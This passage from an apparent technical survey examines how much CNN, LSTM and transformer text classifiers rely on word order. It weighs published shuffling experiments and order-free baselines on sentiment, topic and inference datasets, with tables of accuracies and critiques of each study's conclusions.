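| ESIM, MNLI, other genres | 76.22% | 74.20% | 69.77% |
| DR-BiLSTM, SNLI | 88.28% | 86.90% | 82.81% |
| DR-BiLSTM, MNLI, same genres | 76.90% | 73.27% | 70.11% |
| DR-BiLSTM, MNLI, other genres | 77.49% | 73.25% | 70.70% |

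Training on shuffled words lowered these networks' accuracy by 1.4 to 4.2 points, so word order contributes something to natural language inference, and the near-zero drop that Shen and colleagues found on SNLI doesn't carry over to better models. Nie and colleagues stress how small the drops are, and conclude that the standard test sets can't distinguish networks that capture how the parts of a sentence combine from those that don't.

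The last column is more surprising. Replacing the recurrent layers lowered scores by 5.5 to 7.2 points, considerably more than shuffling did. Networks trained on shuffled sentences kept 38% to 76% of the gain from recurrent layers, although they had almost no chance to learn about word order. Recurrent layers must therefore also help in some other way, most likely by letting each word's vector depend on the other words in the sentence, regardless of their order. If so, an LSTM's lead over an order-free baseline overestimates how much word order contributes.

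### Both networks on the same shuffled texts

None of these experiments compares an LSTM with a CNN. Taware and colleagues did, in *ShufText*. They shuffled only the test texts, and these are the same-prediction rates:

| Dataset | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (two labels) | 93.29% | 92.20% |
| TREC (six labels) | 85.84% | 94.18% |

On SST-2, the LSTM lost slightly more of its correct predictions than the CNN did. The difference is 1.09 percentage points, or about 16 sentences if each network had classified some 1,500 of the 1,821 test sentences correctly. With samples of that size, chance alone could easily produce this difference.

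After shuffling, the CNN lost 14.16% of its correct predictions on TREC and the LSTM lost 5.82%. If each had about 450 of the 500 questions right, the CNN changed its answer on about 64 questions and the LSTM on about 26. The 8.3-point gap is roughly four times its sampling error, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it. Chance variation in training still could, since another CNN with different random starting weights might have behaved differently.

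Pham and colleagues score the effect of shuffling from 0 (no lost predictions) to 1 (no better than guessing), adjusting for the number of labels. The CNN scores 0.13 on SST-2 and 0.17 on TREC, while the LSTM scores 0.16 on SST-2 and 0.07 on TREC.

The CNN may have been more sensitive than the LSTM on TREC because the type of a question often depends on two neighbouring words. *How many* signals a numeric answer, while *how* on its own usually signals a description. A filter that matches *how* followed by *many* scores much lower when a shuffle separates them, and in a ten-word question a given pair stays together in only one in ten shuffles. An LSTM that responds to *many* wherever it occurs would be less affected. Even if this explanation is wrong, the CNN's predictions on TREC clearly depended on word order.

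Taware and colleagues take the high rates as a sign that classifiers rely too much on key words, though in sentiment classification it is often reasonable to keep the same label after the words are shuffled.

In their other experiment, the networks were trained to put shuffled texts in a separate class. On SST-2, the CNN recognised 61.28% of new shuffled texts and the LSTM 33.06%.

The CNN's lead makes sense given how max pooling works. A shuffled sentence nearly always contains a pair of adjacent words that almost never occurs in English, such as *the of*. A filter that detects such pairs needs to find only one, anywhere in the sentence, and max pooling passes its response to the classifier. An LSTM has to detect the pair and then keep that information in memory until the last word. It could learn to do this, so its 33% recognition rate reflects its training more than the limits of what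 an LSTM can represent. Recognition rates also depend on how readily a network uses the new label. A network that labeled every text as shuffled would score 100%, so the rates are most informative alongside the share of normal texts that each network wrongly labels as shuffled.

The CNN gave 93% of texts the same sentiment label after shuffling, but the same kind of network could detect shuffled text in most cases when trained to do so.

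### Shuffled pairs of sentences

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, compared convolutional and recurrent networks on natural language inference. They trained each network on normal MNLI pairs, then shuffled both sentences of each test pair 100 times, moving every word from its original position each time. They excluded pairs containing a sentence of fewer than six words, because such short sentences have too few possible orderings. This left 6,655 of the 9,815 test pairs from the same genres as the training data and 3,671 of the 9,824 SNLI test pairs, so the SNLI results cover mainly longer sentences.

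Their best-known figure is for RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. For 98.7% of the MNLI pairs, it chose the correct label on at least one of the 100 shuffles. We can learn very little from this, because a network that picked one of the three labels at random for every shuffle would almost always get at least one of 100 right.

A more useful measure is the average share of shuffles that keep the correct label, among the pairs that the network classified correctly in normal order. If $D^c$ is the set of these pairs and $k_i$ is the number of shuffles of pair $i$ with the correct label, then

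$$P^c = \frac{1}{|D^c|} \sum_{i \in D^c} \frac{k_i}{100}$$

$P^c$ is the rate at which a model keeps the same prediction after a text's words are shuffled, averaged over 100 shuffles per text. A bag-of-words model would score 100%. ConvNet is the convolutional network. The recurrent networks are a bidirectional LSTM and InferSent, a bidirectional LSTM that applies max pooling to its states. Each cell gives the accuracy on normal text, then $P^c$. The last column is for OCNLI, a Chinese inference dataset on which Sinha and colleagues trained the networks separately.

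| Network | MNLI | SNLI | OCNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 63.1%, 77.3% | 50.1%, 80.9% | 40.7%, 80.8% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 66.2%, 80.0% | 55.2%, 77.1% | 56.6%, 70.1% |
| InferSent | 65.8%, 84.2% | 56.0%, 82.4% | 57.3%, 77.1% |
| RoBERTa | 90.6%, 70.7% | 88.3%, 76.0% | 78.4%, 72.6% |

After shuffling, the ConvNet lost more of its correct labels than the plain LSTM on MNLI, and fewer on SNLI. The largest gap suggesting that shuffling hurts LSTMs more was on OCNLI, where the ConvNet kept 80.8% of its correct labels and the LSTM kept 70.1%. But the ConvNet classified only 40.7% of the OCNLI pairs correctly, and guessing would get about a third right. A network that gives most pairs the same label will keep doing so after a shuffle, whatever it has learned about word order, so the ConvNet's high rate is almost no evidence that it relies less on order.

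The two recurrent networks also differ from each other by 4 to 7 points, about as much as the LSTM differs from the ConvNet on the English datasets. InferSent kept more of its labels on all three datasets, possibly because max pooling discards the positions of the highest values in an LSTM, as it does in a CNN. The results therefore depend on which LSTM is tested. The ConvNet also doesn't represent all CNNs, since it appears to follow a hierarchical design rather than Kim's single layer.

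Shuffling also turned some wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy fell less than the rates suggest. Sinha and colleagues report the accuracy on normal pairs $A$, the share of pairs $\Omega$ with at least one correctly classified shuffle, and $P^f$, the average share of correct shuffles among pairs that the network first got wrong and then got right at least once. If every pair that was right in normal order stays right in at least one shuffle,

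$$\text{accuracy on shuffled pairs} \approx A\,P^c + (\Omega - A)\,P^f$$

For the ConvNet on MNLI this gives $0.631 \times 0.773 + 0.295 \times 0.340$, or about 59%, 4 points below its accuracy on normal text. The plain LSTM also lost about 4 points and InferSent about 2. RoBERTa fell from 90.6% to about 67%. Its accuracy on normal text was much higher, and the older networks were much closer to a bag of words.

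The networks weren't quite bag-of-words models, though. When Sinha and colleagues kept a quarter, a half or three quarters of the words in one block and shuffled the rest around it, the networks accepted more of the shuffled pairs as the overlap with the original word sequences grew. Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the networks were rebuilding the grammar from the words. When a shuffle happened to put words next to the parts of speech that usually surround them, acceptance rose for the transformers but stayed level or fell for the ConvNet, the LSTM and InferSent. These older networks were also less confident about shuffled pairs than the transformers were.

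People find shuffled pairs hard too. Two experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58.1% and 37.8% right, where guessing would get a third right. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with RoBERTa, which had classified all 200 correctly, but they had chosen the pairs for that reason, so the comparison is biased in RoBERTa's favour. The better expert's score shows that shuffled pairs still contain evidence about the label, such as how many words the two sentences share.

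Two further experiments, both on transformers, show how much the results depend on training. RoBERTa trained on shuffled pairs scored 87.7% on normal MNLI pairs, a loss of 2.9 points, which is within the range Nie and colleagues found for their LSTM-based networks. The other experiment trained RoBERTa to assign equal probability to each label when the words were shuffled. The share of MNLI pairs with at least one accepted shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal pairs went from 90.5% to 90.8%. RoBERTa could therefore distinguish shuffled pairs from normal ones, but ordinary training did not require it to use the difference. The CNN that learned to recognise shuffled SST-2 sentences is a similar case.

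### Swaps that change the meaning

Nie and colleagues also ran the cleaner kind of test, with pairs of fluent sentences made of the same words. They took 971 sentences from SNLI and swapped subject and object, for example turning *a dog chases a man* into *a man chases a dog*. Most people say the two sentences contradict each other. For another 1,783 pairs, they attached an adjective to one noun in the first sentence and to a different noun in the second, as in *a tall man greets a boy* and *a man greets a tall boy*. Neither of these sentences follows from the other or rules it out, so the right label is "neutral".

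These are the percentages of pairs that the networks labelled correctly after ordinary training on SNLI:

| Network | Subject and object swapped | Adjective moved |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over separate words, no order | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| ESIM (bidirectional LSTM) | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| DR-BiLSTM | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| DIIN (convolution over word matches) | 4.5% | 44.6% |
| People | 84% | 88% |

The LSTM-based networks did hardly better than the network that ignores order. They mostly predicted that the second sentence follows from the first, which is a reasonable rule for SNLI, where two sentences with the same words seldom contradict each other. They still scored about 88% on the normal SNLI pairs, so a high score on a standard test is very weak evidence that a network uses order.

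DIIN, which stands out, compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other and applies convolution layers to the resulting grid. Nie and colleagues think the convolution probably lets it connect an adjective with the noun beside it, but it still fails to connect a subject with a distant object. This is what one would expect from narrow filters. However, DIIN isn't a text CNN in the usual sense, and it differs from the LSTM-based networks in other ways, so the table can't show that convolution is responsible.

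Nie and colleagues then added 20,000 pairs with swapped subjects and objects to each pass through ESIM's training data. ESIM's score on swapped subjects and objects rose from 2.1% to 99.1%, but its score on moved adjectives was only 6.5%. When they added pairs with moved adjectives instead, ESIM scored 99.6% on moved adjectives and 1.0% on swapped subjects and objects. The LSTM in ESIM could evidently represent the word order needed for either task, but it learned to use only the kind of order that the added pairs required.

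### LSTMs on tasks that need order

LSTMs depend on word order when their task requires it. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) studied LSTM language models, which predict each word from the words before it, and measured how much worse the predictions became when parts of the preceding text were rearranged. Shuffling nearby words with each other made predictions worse only if those words were among the most recent 20 or so. More than about 50 words back, order of any kind had almost no effect, though it still mattered which words had occurred.

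Even in language modeling, where training strongly favors learning word order, the LSTM uses order mostly locally, within about twenty words. That is much more than a filter of width 5 can cover, but it is a small part of a 400-word film review. A sentiment classifier is unlikely to make better use of distant order, because it learns from one label per text, while a language model learns from a new prediction at every word.

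*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) tests what information an LSTM stores about a sentence, separately from how well it can use that information. An LSTM encoder turns a sentence into a vector, from which an LSTM decoder has to reproduce the sentence. Small classifiers then predict facts about the sentence from the vector, such as which of two words came first. They did nearly as well on shuffled sentences as on normal ones, although the encoder was trained only on normal sentences, so the vector records word order even when the sentence makes no sense.

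Shuffling affected the decoder much more. Its BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences the output shares with the original, fell from 32.5 to 8.2 for vectors of 1,000 numbers. An LSTM can therefore be very sensitive to shuffling or hardly sensitive at all, depending on which part of its work one measures.

For averaged word vectors, shuffling reduced the order classifier's accuracy to chance. An average contains no order, so the classifier's correct answers on normal sentences came from regularities in English word order, such as *the* usually coming before *dog*. Shuffling lowers the accuracy of text classifiers so little partly because much of the order in a normal sentence is predictable from its words and adds no information.

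### Does shuffling hurt LSTMs more than CNNs?

The evidence doesn't support the claim that shuffling words hurts LSTMs more than CNNs. Researchers have shuffled the test texts for both kinds of network and published the results on five datasets. The plain LSTM lost more of its correct predictions on three (SST-2, SNLI and OCNLI), and the CNN lost more on two (TREC and MNLI). The difference on SST-2 is within sampling error, and the one on OCNLI depends on a CNN that barely worked. On SNLI the plain LSTM lost 3.8 points more than the CNN, but InferSent, which is also an LSTM, lost slightly less than the CNN. The clearest gap between two networks that both worked is on TREC, where the CNN lost more.

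In the broadest of these studies, Clouâtre and colleagues trained a ConvNet with filters of width 3 and a bidirectional LSTM on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks that includes sentiment, inference and paraphrase. They trained each network five times and tested it on 49 rearranged versions of the texts. The two networks behaved much like each other and like the transformers, although the researchers had thought a ConvNet might depend on different kinds of order because it is limited to local information. Both networks' scores correlated with the share of neighbouring character pairs that survived the rearrangement, and only weakly with how far the characters had moved. The ConvNet did no better than chance on one inference task, so its shuffling results on that task are uninformative.

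These results are useful evidence that CNNs and LSTMs respond alike to shuffling, but more limited evidence about word order. Of the 49 rearrangements, 27 move characters and 11 move pieces of words, which can destroy the words. Only the other 11 move whole words, and these leave most character pairs intact. The strong relationship with character pairs may therefore show mainly that networks fail when they can't recognise the words.

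Shuffling hurts a network only to the extent that it learned to rely on word order in training. The claim that it hurts LSTMs more is based instead on how much order they can represent. For sentiment and inference, LSTMs relied on little order information, and a CNN with short filters could learn much of it too. In an extreme case, a transformer that Clouâtre and colleagues trained from scratch received the position of every word as input, yet rearranging whole words had no effect on its scores.

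TREC would be the best dataset for retesting the claim, because the gap there is large enough to check with a few training runs of each network. Shuffling the training questions too would help show whether the CNN's extra losses in accuracy come from the removal of useful word order or only from unfamiliar word pairs.

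## How much word order the classification tasks need

Shuffling tests measure how much a trained network depends on word order. To find out how much word order helps with a task, researchers can train two classifiers on unshuffled texts, one that can use order and one that can't, and compare their errors. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the classifiers are otherwise alike, since other differences between them can also affect their errors.

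### Ordered and unordered windows

The closest match comes from Johnson and Zhang, who trained seq-convolution and bow-convolution on the same 25,000 reviews. On both IMDB and Elec, their tuning procedure chose the same settings for the two networks: windows of three words, 1,000 filters and one maximum per filter. The only remaining difference is whether a filter has separate weights for each slot. They also trained linear support vector machines (SVMs) on bags of words and n-grams, and repeated the comparison on RCV1, where the task was to assign each news story one of 55 topics. These are the error rates:

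| Classifier | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on single words | 11.36% | 11.71% | 10.76% |
| SVM on words and bigrams | 9.74% | 9.05% | 10.59% |
| SVM on words, bigrams and trigrams | 9.42% | 8.71% | 10.69% |
| Bow-convolution | 8.66% | 8.39% | 9.33% |
| Seq-convolution | 8.39% | 7.64% | 9.96% |

Using word order inside the window prevented about 188 errors on Elec's 25,000 test reviews and about 68 on IMDB. The IMDB difference is small enough that another training run might give a different result. Most of the improvement over single words came without that order. Moving from the single-word SVM to bow-convolution lowered the error rate by 2.70 percentage points on IMDB and 3.32 on Elec, and separate weights for each word position in the window lowered it by another 0.27 and 0.75. The larger step also replaced a linear model with a neural network, so not all of its improvement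 can be attributed to the windows.

Bow-convolution still represents which words appear together in a window. The comparison therefore measures only how much a filter gains from the order of the three words in that window, not the full contribution of word order to classifying these reviews.

The difference between sentiment and topic classification is clearer in the SVM results. Adding bigrams removed 14% of the errors on IMDB and 23% on Elec, and trigrams removed a few more. On RCV1, a topic dataset, the error rates of the three SVMs are within 0.17 percentage points of each other. Many of the useful phrases in reviews are also rare. When Johnson and Zhang reduced the trigram SVM's vocabulary from all words and n-grams (up to 5 million) to the 30,000 most frequent, its error rate rose from 9.42% to 10.14% on IMDB and stayed at 10.68% on RCV1.

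A linear classifier can also use this local order. One that weights each n-gram by how unevenly it occurs in the two classes had an error rate of 8.13% on IMDB, slightly lower than the seq-convolution CNN's 8.39%. The CNN did better on Elec, with 7.64% against 8.11%. The same n-gram weighting did badly on news topics, with an error rate of 13.97%.

### Why the news result is harder to read

On RCV1, bow-convolution made about 310 fewer errors than seq-convolution on 49,838 test stories. Johnson and Zhang conclude that on this task, having fewer weights to learn helped more than keeping the word order in each window. They may well be right, but the two networks weren't matched this time. The bow-convolution network had 20-word windows and averaged its scores over ten stretches of the story, and either difference could explain the gap.

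Johnson and Zhang also removed stop words and numbers from the news stories before training. Neither network could use the order of function words, so the small benefit of word order on RCV1 is partly a result of this preprocessing.

"Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks" (Johnson and Zhang, 2015) describes itself as the first work to use word order successfully for topic classification. Its best topic classifier uses order in an unusual way, ignoring the sequence of words inside each window and getting its information about order from the ten stretches of the document that it pools separately. Seq-convolution beat the SVMs trained on n-grams by 0.6 points or more, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gain to word order.

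Johnson and Zhang also compared the error rates of their seq-convolution network with the best that other researchers had reported for linear models on the eight larger datasets Conneau and colleagues had used. The CNN had a lower error rate on all eight. It made 9% fewer errors than the linear models on AG News (news stories in four topics) and 10% fewer on Yahoo Answers, but 21% fewer on Yelp Polarity and 46% fewer on Amazon reviews with two labels. The gains didn't divide perfectly between topic and sentiment tasks, since the CNN made 21% fewer errors on Sogou, a set of Chinese news stories, and only about 15% fewer on the two review datasets with five grades.

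### Classifiers that only pool word embeddings

Shen and colleagues built their order-free models, which pass the average of the word embeddings, the maximum or both to a small classifier, to find out how far a network could get without any other way of combining words. They compared these models with CNNs and LSTMs on 17 datasets, and also quoted results for fastText, a linear classifier on averaged word embeddings, with and without embeddings for bigrams. These are test accuracies on four of the datasets with longer texts:

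| Classifier | Yahoo Answers (topics) | AG News (topics) | Yelp Polarity | Yelp, five grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and maximum of embeddings | 73.53% | 92.66% | 93.76% | 61.11% |
| One-layer LSTM | 70.84% | 86.06% | 94.74% | 58.17% |
| Better of two word CNNs | 70.94% | 91.45% | 95.11% | 59.48% |
| fastText, single words | 72.0% | 91.5% | 93.8% | 60.4% |
| fastText, words and bigrams | 72.3% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 63.9% |
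| Hierarchical pooling | 73.48% | 92.48% | 95.81% | 63.79% |

The pooled embeddings beat the CNNs and the LSTM on both topic datasets and lost to them on Yelp Polarity. Shen and colleagues conclude that classifying sentiment requires word order and classifying topics mostly doesn't. But the pooled embeddings also beat the CNNs and the LSTM on Yelp reviews with five grades, also a sentiment task, so the results support that conclusion less clearly than they suggest.

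The CNN and LSTM figures in these columns also come from an earlier paper by other researchers, who trained their models differently. The LSTM that Shen and colleagues trained for their shuffling test scored 72.78% on Yahoo Answers, almost two points more than the LSTM in the table. The order-free model leads that LSTM by less than one point, compared with 2.7 points over the LSTM in the table.

The two fastText rows are better evidence because they come from the same kind of model. Bigrams added 0.3 points on Yahoo Answers, 1.0 on AG News, 1.9 on Yelp Polarity and 3.5 on the five-grade Yelp reviews. Johnson and Zhang's SVMs show the same pattern on mostly different data.

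Shen and colleagues offer a good explanation for the pattern. They trained the max-only model on Yahoo Answers and listed the words with the highest values in each embedding dimension. The top words in one dimension included *system32*, *cobol* and *dhcp*, and those in another included *billups*, *midfield* and *juventus*. Such words are rare (*win32* occurs 276 times in the 1.4 million training texts), but a text that contains one is almost certainly about computers or sport, wherever the word appears. *Great* is much more common, but it is a much less reliable sign of a positive review because a reviewer can write *not great*.

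Order-sensitive networks also need more labelled texts. With 0.1% of the Yahoo training data, about 1,400 texts, the pooled embeddings reached 56.10% accuracy, the LSTM 42.37% and the CNN 25.32%. Guessing would give 10%. On a dataset that small, a bag of words is the better choice even if word order would help a network with enough data to learn it.

Pooled embeddings did best on four of five sentence-pair datasets, where the task is to detect inference, paraphrase or an answer to a question. But the stronger LSTM-based networks that Nie and colleagues trained gained a little from word order on the same inference tasks, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that such tasks don't need word order.

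### Hierarchical pooling

The last row of the table belongs to a model that Shen and colleagues designed after reading the reviews their LSTM misclassified when it had trained on shuffled text. The evidence in those reviews lay in short phrases, so they pooled in two steps. The model averages the embeddings inside each window of $h$ words, then takes the maximum of each dimension over all windows:

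$$z_k = \max_i \; \frac{1}{h} \sum_{r=1}^{h} x_{i+r-1,\,k}$$

Here $x_{i,k}$ is dimension $k$ of the embedding of word $i$. The first step groups neighbouring words, and the second keeps the strongest group. Accuracy on Yelp Polarity rose from 93.76% to 95.81%, which removes about a third of the errors, and accuracy on the five-grade reviews rose by 2.7 points. Accuracy fell slightly on the two topic datasets. Because the embeddings and the training procedure were the same, this is good evidence that knowing which words are next to each other helps classify reviews but not topics.

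Shen and colleagues describe the gain as word-order information, but an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so *not great* and *great not* produce the same vector. So do *not really good* and *really not good*, which they mention as phrases that differ only in word order. In *the food was not really good* and *the food was really not good*, only one of the four three-word windows holds different words: *food was not* in the first sentence and *food was really* in the second.

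The formula is a bow-convolution. Each embedding dimension $k$ acts as a filter that gives word $w$ the weight $x_{w,k}/h$ in every slot. Shen and colleagues adjusted the embeddings in training or passed them through a trained layer, so the model learned its filter weights as any other text CNN does. They count the model as having no weights for composition, which is true in the sense that it adds none to the embeddings. Their 95.81% is the accuracy of a bow-convolution network with 300 filters.

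Johnson and Zhang's one-layer seq-convolution network had an accuracy of 96.56% (an error rate of 3.44%) on the same dataset. The 0.75-point difference between the two networks reflects the combined effect of word order inside the window, a larger number of filters and every other difference between them.

The hierarchical model gained even more on Sogou, where accuracy rose from 91.3% with plain pooling to 96.2% with windows of five words, compared with 95.6% for a CNN and 95.2% for an LSTM. Shen and colleagues infer that Chinese is more sensitive than English to local word order, but their result shows only that it is more sensitive to grouping. The dataset's use of Pinyin may be responsible. Pinyin spells words by sound, so many different words look alike and a neighbouring syllable helps to tell them apart.

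### Short sentences and stronger baselines

On single sentences, the same pooled models performed worse than Kim's CNN. Shen and colleagues suggest that order matters more in short texts because the words alone carry less information. However, an earlier paper shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on which order-free model is used.

Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, tested what they call a deep averaging network. It averages the word embeddings, passes the average through three hidden layers and classifies the result. In training, the network leaves out a random 30% of the words each time it reads a text. The table sets it beside the best of Shen and colleagues' pooled models for each dataset and the best version of Kim's CNN:

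| Classifier | MR | SST-2 | SST, five grades | Subjectivity | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled embeddings | 78.2% | 84.3% | 46.1% | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| Deep averaging network | 80.3% | 86.3% | 47.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Kim's CNN | 81.5% | 88.1% | 48.0% | 93.4% | 93.6% |

On MR, the CNN beats an order-free model by 3.3 points in one comparison and 1.2 in the other. Madasu and Rao's averaged embeddings scored 75.69%, which would make the lead almost six points. All three comparisons use the same sentences, so the differences come from how well each group built and trained its baseline. A weak baseline makes word order look more valuable than it is, which probably accounts for part of several of the larger gaps in the literature.

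Length can't fully explain the CNN's lead either. The subjectivity sentences are about as short as the film review sentences, but the gap on subjectivity is 0.4 points. The TREC questions are shorter still, and the gap there is seven questions out of 500.

Depth helps an averaging network because the average of a sentence's word vectors changes very little when one word changes. Iyyer and colleagues took the sentence *the film's performances were awesome* and replaced the last word with *cool*, *okay*, *underwhelming* and *the worst*. Without hidden layers, the vectors for the new sentences were hardly distinguishable from the original. Each added layer pushed the negative sentences further from the original, although the network still had no information about word order.

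They then collected 92 sentences on which the averaging network should fail, each with a negation and the word *but*, from the development and test sets of SST. The averaging network got 53.3% of them right on the five-grade scale, which is higher than its accuracy on the full test set. A recursive network, which combines words along the sentence's grammatical tree, got 51.1%, or two fewer sentences.

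The averaging network treats *not* and *n't* as negative words in themselves. This often works because many sentences that contain a negation are unfavourable, but the network labels *the movie was not bad* as negative. On the 48 positive sentences in the set, it got 18 right and the recursive network got 20. Classifying the sentences correctly requires knowing what *not* applies to, which neither network could work out reliably. Their similar scores therefore don't rule out gains from a better order-sensitive model.

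Using sentence structure can even be a disadvantage. Iyyer and colleagues also trained an averaging network, which ignores sentence structure, and a recursive network, which uses it, to identify the subject of a quiz question from a description of four to six sentences. With quiz questions alone, the recursive network did better, at 73.7% against 71.8%. When they added 49,581 sentences from Wikipedia, the averaging network rose to 77.1% and the recursive one only to 73.9%. Quiz questions are full of commands like *Identify this British author*, which Wikipedia almost never uses. Iyyer and colleagues think this difference in sentence structure limited what the recursive network, but not the averaging one, could learn from the extra text.

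### Topics and sentiment in a recent review

These experiments are around ten years old, but the topic results have held up. Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, a survey that now covers methods published up to May 2026, ran their own linear baselines and set them beside published results. Four of their datasets with one label per text are about topics: 20 Newsgroups, two selections of Reuters stories with 8 and 52 topics (R8 and R52), and Ohsumed, which sorts medical abstracts by disease. The fifth is MR. These are accuracies:

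| Dataset | SVM, single words | SVM, up to trigrams | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 83.44% | 83.39% | 82.15% | 75.43% | 87.21% |
| R8 | 97.49% | 97.21% | 95.71% | 96.09% | 98.03% |
| R52 | 94.70% | 93.85% | 87.59% | 90.48% | 96.17% |
| Ohsumed | 67.40% | 69.30% | 58.44% | 51.10% | 71.46% |
| MR | 76.36% | 77.35% | 77.75% | 77.33% | 86.61% |

On all four topic datasets, an SVM whose only input was which words occur in a text beat both the CNN and the LSTM. The largest gap was 16 points, on Ohsumed. That dataset has only 3,357 training texts, too few for a network with many weights, and it is the only topic dataset where longer n-grams helped.

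The pretrained transformer BERT beat the better SVM by half a point to four points on topics and by nine points on MR. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions, BERT's F1 score was 54.18, 14 points higher than the 40.07 of the best network trained on word counts. Scherp and colleagues assume that the networks trained on word counts fall behind because word order matters for sentiment.

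The CNN and the LSTM in the same table can also use word order, but on MR they scored within about half a point of the trigram SVM. If order were the main reason for BERT's lead, they should have scored closer to BERT. BERT has also learned from a huge amount of text how a word's meaning depends on its context, and comparisons on intact text can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of using word order.

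The survey also lists accuracies for CNNs on MR that range from 77.75% to 81.5%. For BERT, Scherp and colleagues found published accuracies on the same dataset that differed by up to 13 points, and they attribute much of the difference to the learning rate and other training choices. A two-point gap between an order-free model in one paper and a CNN in another is well within this variation, so it is weak evidence that one model is better.

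### Tasks where order ought to matter

Political scientists also classify texts, for example to find news articles that describe a military dispute between states. Chang and Masterson (2020), in *Using Word Order in Political Text Classification with Long Short-term Memory Models*, note that simple classifiers often do this well. They expect an LSTM to help when earlier words in a document change the meaning of later ones, and they use Chinese social media posts and US newspaper articles to examine when it does.

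Suppose an article first mentions a naval exercise and then describes an attack on a port. No window of five words contains both events, so a text CNN can combine them only in its final layer. But a bag of words with a hidden layer could also learn that *exercise* and *attack* in the same article seldom indicate a dispute. Under the condition that Chang and Masterson describe, a model must combine distant words, but only some such cases depend on which word came first.

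Grading the English of language learners seems more likely to need word order, since advanced learners differ from others in the sentences they can build. *Predicting CEFRL levels in learner English* (2018) compared an LSTM with a linear model on word counts in four grading tasks. The LSTM did about as well on two of them and slightly worse at telling advanced learners apart, where sentence structure should have helped. The paper attributes this to the small amount of data and the inconsistent essay topics. That explanation fits the results on small datasets above, and it means we can't tell from this experiment whether word order helps with the task.

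One experiment seems to show that emphasis selection depends heavily on word order. In this task, a model chooses which words in a short text, such as a slogan on a poster, a designer should make stand out. Anand, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *MIDAS at SemEval-2020 Task 10*, trained eight models, combining each of four pretrained transformers with either an LSTM or a plain layer on top. They measured the overlap between the words each model ranked highest and the words people had chosen most often. On normal text, the models scored between 0.68 and 0.79. When they were trained on shuffled texts and tested on normal ones, all eight scored between 0.31 and 0.33, while random guessing scored 0.31. The researchers conclude that word order is very important for this task.

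The fall is too steep for that explanation. In the same paper, people emphasised nouns and adjectives more than half of the time and words like *the* about 14% of the time. A model that ignored word order could use this difference to do much better than chance. Shuffling shouldn't have stopped the models from learning the difference, as long as each word kept its label.

Anand and colleagues don't say whether they moved the labels along with the words. If the labels stayed in place, the models trained on labels that belonged to other words and were bound to score near chance whether or not order matters. It seems most likely that the labels stayed in place, since even the preference for nouns disappeared. This problem doesn't arise when a text has a single label, because shuffling the words leaves the label unchanged.

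Shen and colleagues provide more reliable figures for tasks that label each word. They tested chunking, which marks the phrases in a sentence, and name recognition. All their models ended in a layer that takes neighbouring labels into account, but in the order-free model that layer received each word's embedding with no information about the surrounding words. The order-free model had an F1 score of 90.34 on chunking, compared with 94.32 for a CNN and 94.46 for a bidirectional LSTM. On name recognition, the three models scored 86.28, 89.59 and 90.10 respectively. Because the CNN did nearly as well as the LSTM on both tasks, most of the useful information from neighbouring words seems to lie within a short window.

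## Shuffling tests on pretrained language models

A text CNN that predicts the same label after a text's words are shuffled may be unable to represent word order, or may not need it for the task. Pretrained transformers help distinguish these explanations because they can represent word order. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa receive a position embedding with every word. They are first trained to predict hidden words in a huge amount of unlabelled text (pretraining), then trained on labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning).

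### Fine-tuned transformers on GLUE

In 2020, Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, on six two-label tasks from GLUE. They shuffled one sentence of each correctly classified example and left any second text intact. These are the same-prediction rates, where guessing would give 50%:

| Task | What the model decides | Words shuffled | Blocks of three words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
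|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 56.4% | 71.8% |
| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | 75.7% | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| QQP | Are two questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9% | 89.4% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | Is the review positive? | 84.0% | 90.6% | 97.8% |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 95.3% | 94.3% |

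Only CoLA fell to chance. The rates for the pair tasks are somewhat inflated, because half of the examples are negative and shuffling seldom turns two different questions into duplicates. But even if every negative pair kept its label, the 83.2% rate on QQP means that the models still labeled at least 66% of the duplicate pairs as duplicates after one question was shuffled. By the same arithmetic, at least 79% of the QNLI questions with an answer kept their label.

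Pham and colleagues also looked for the cues the models used instead of word order. On SST-2, they took the sentences that a RoBERTa classifier labelled correctly in five different shuffles, found the word that contributed most to each prediction, and looked it up in a sentiment dictionary. Sentences whose top word was listed as positive were always positive, and those whose top word was listed as negative were negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that one word can label at least 60% of the SST-2 sentences. That looks too high, since the dictionary covered only 57% of the top words and the sentences they examined were about 65% of the set, so the cases they could check come to about 37% of it.

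On QNLI, the cue was words shared by the question and the passage. Of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads, which set how much each word draws on every other word, 15 linked similar words in the two texts, such as *manage* and *managed*, regardless of position. Switching off these 15 heads cut accuracy on the selected examples from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%.

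Extra training made the models more sensitive to word order but hardly improved their accuracy on normal text. After Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa further on sentences with swapped words, its same-prediction rate fell from 84.3% to 77.0% on SST-2 and from 80.8% to 64.0% on RTE. Average accuracy on normal text rose by 1.0 point on RTE and by about 0.1 on the three other pair tasks, and fell by 0.3 on SST-2.

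### Pretraining on shuffled text

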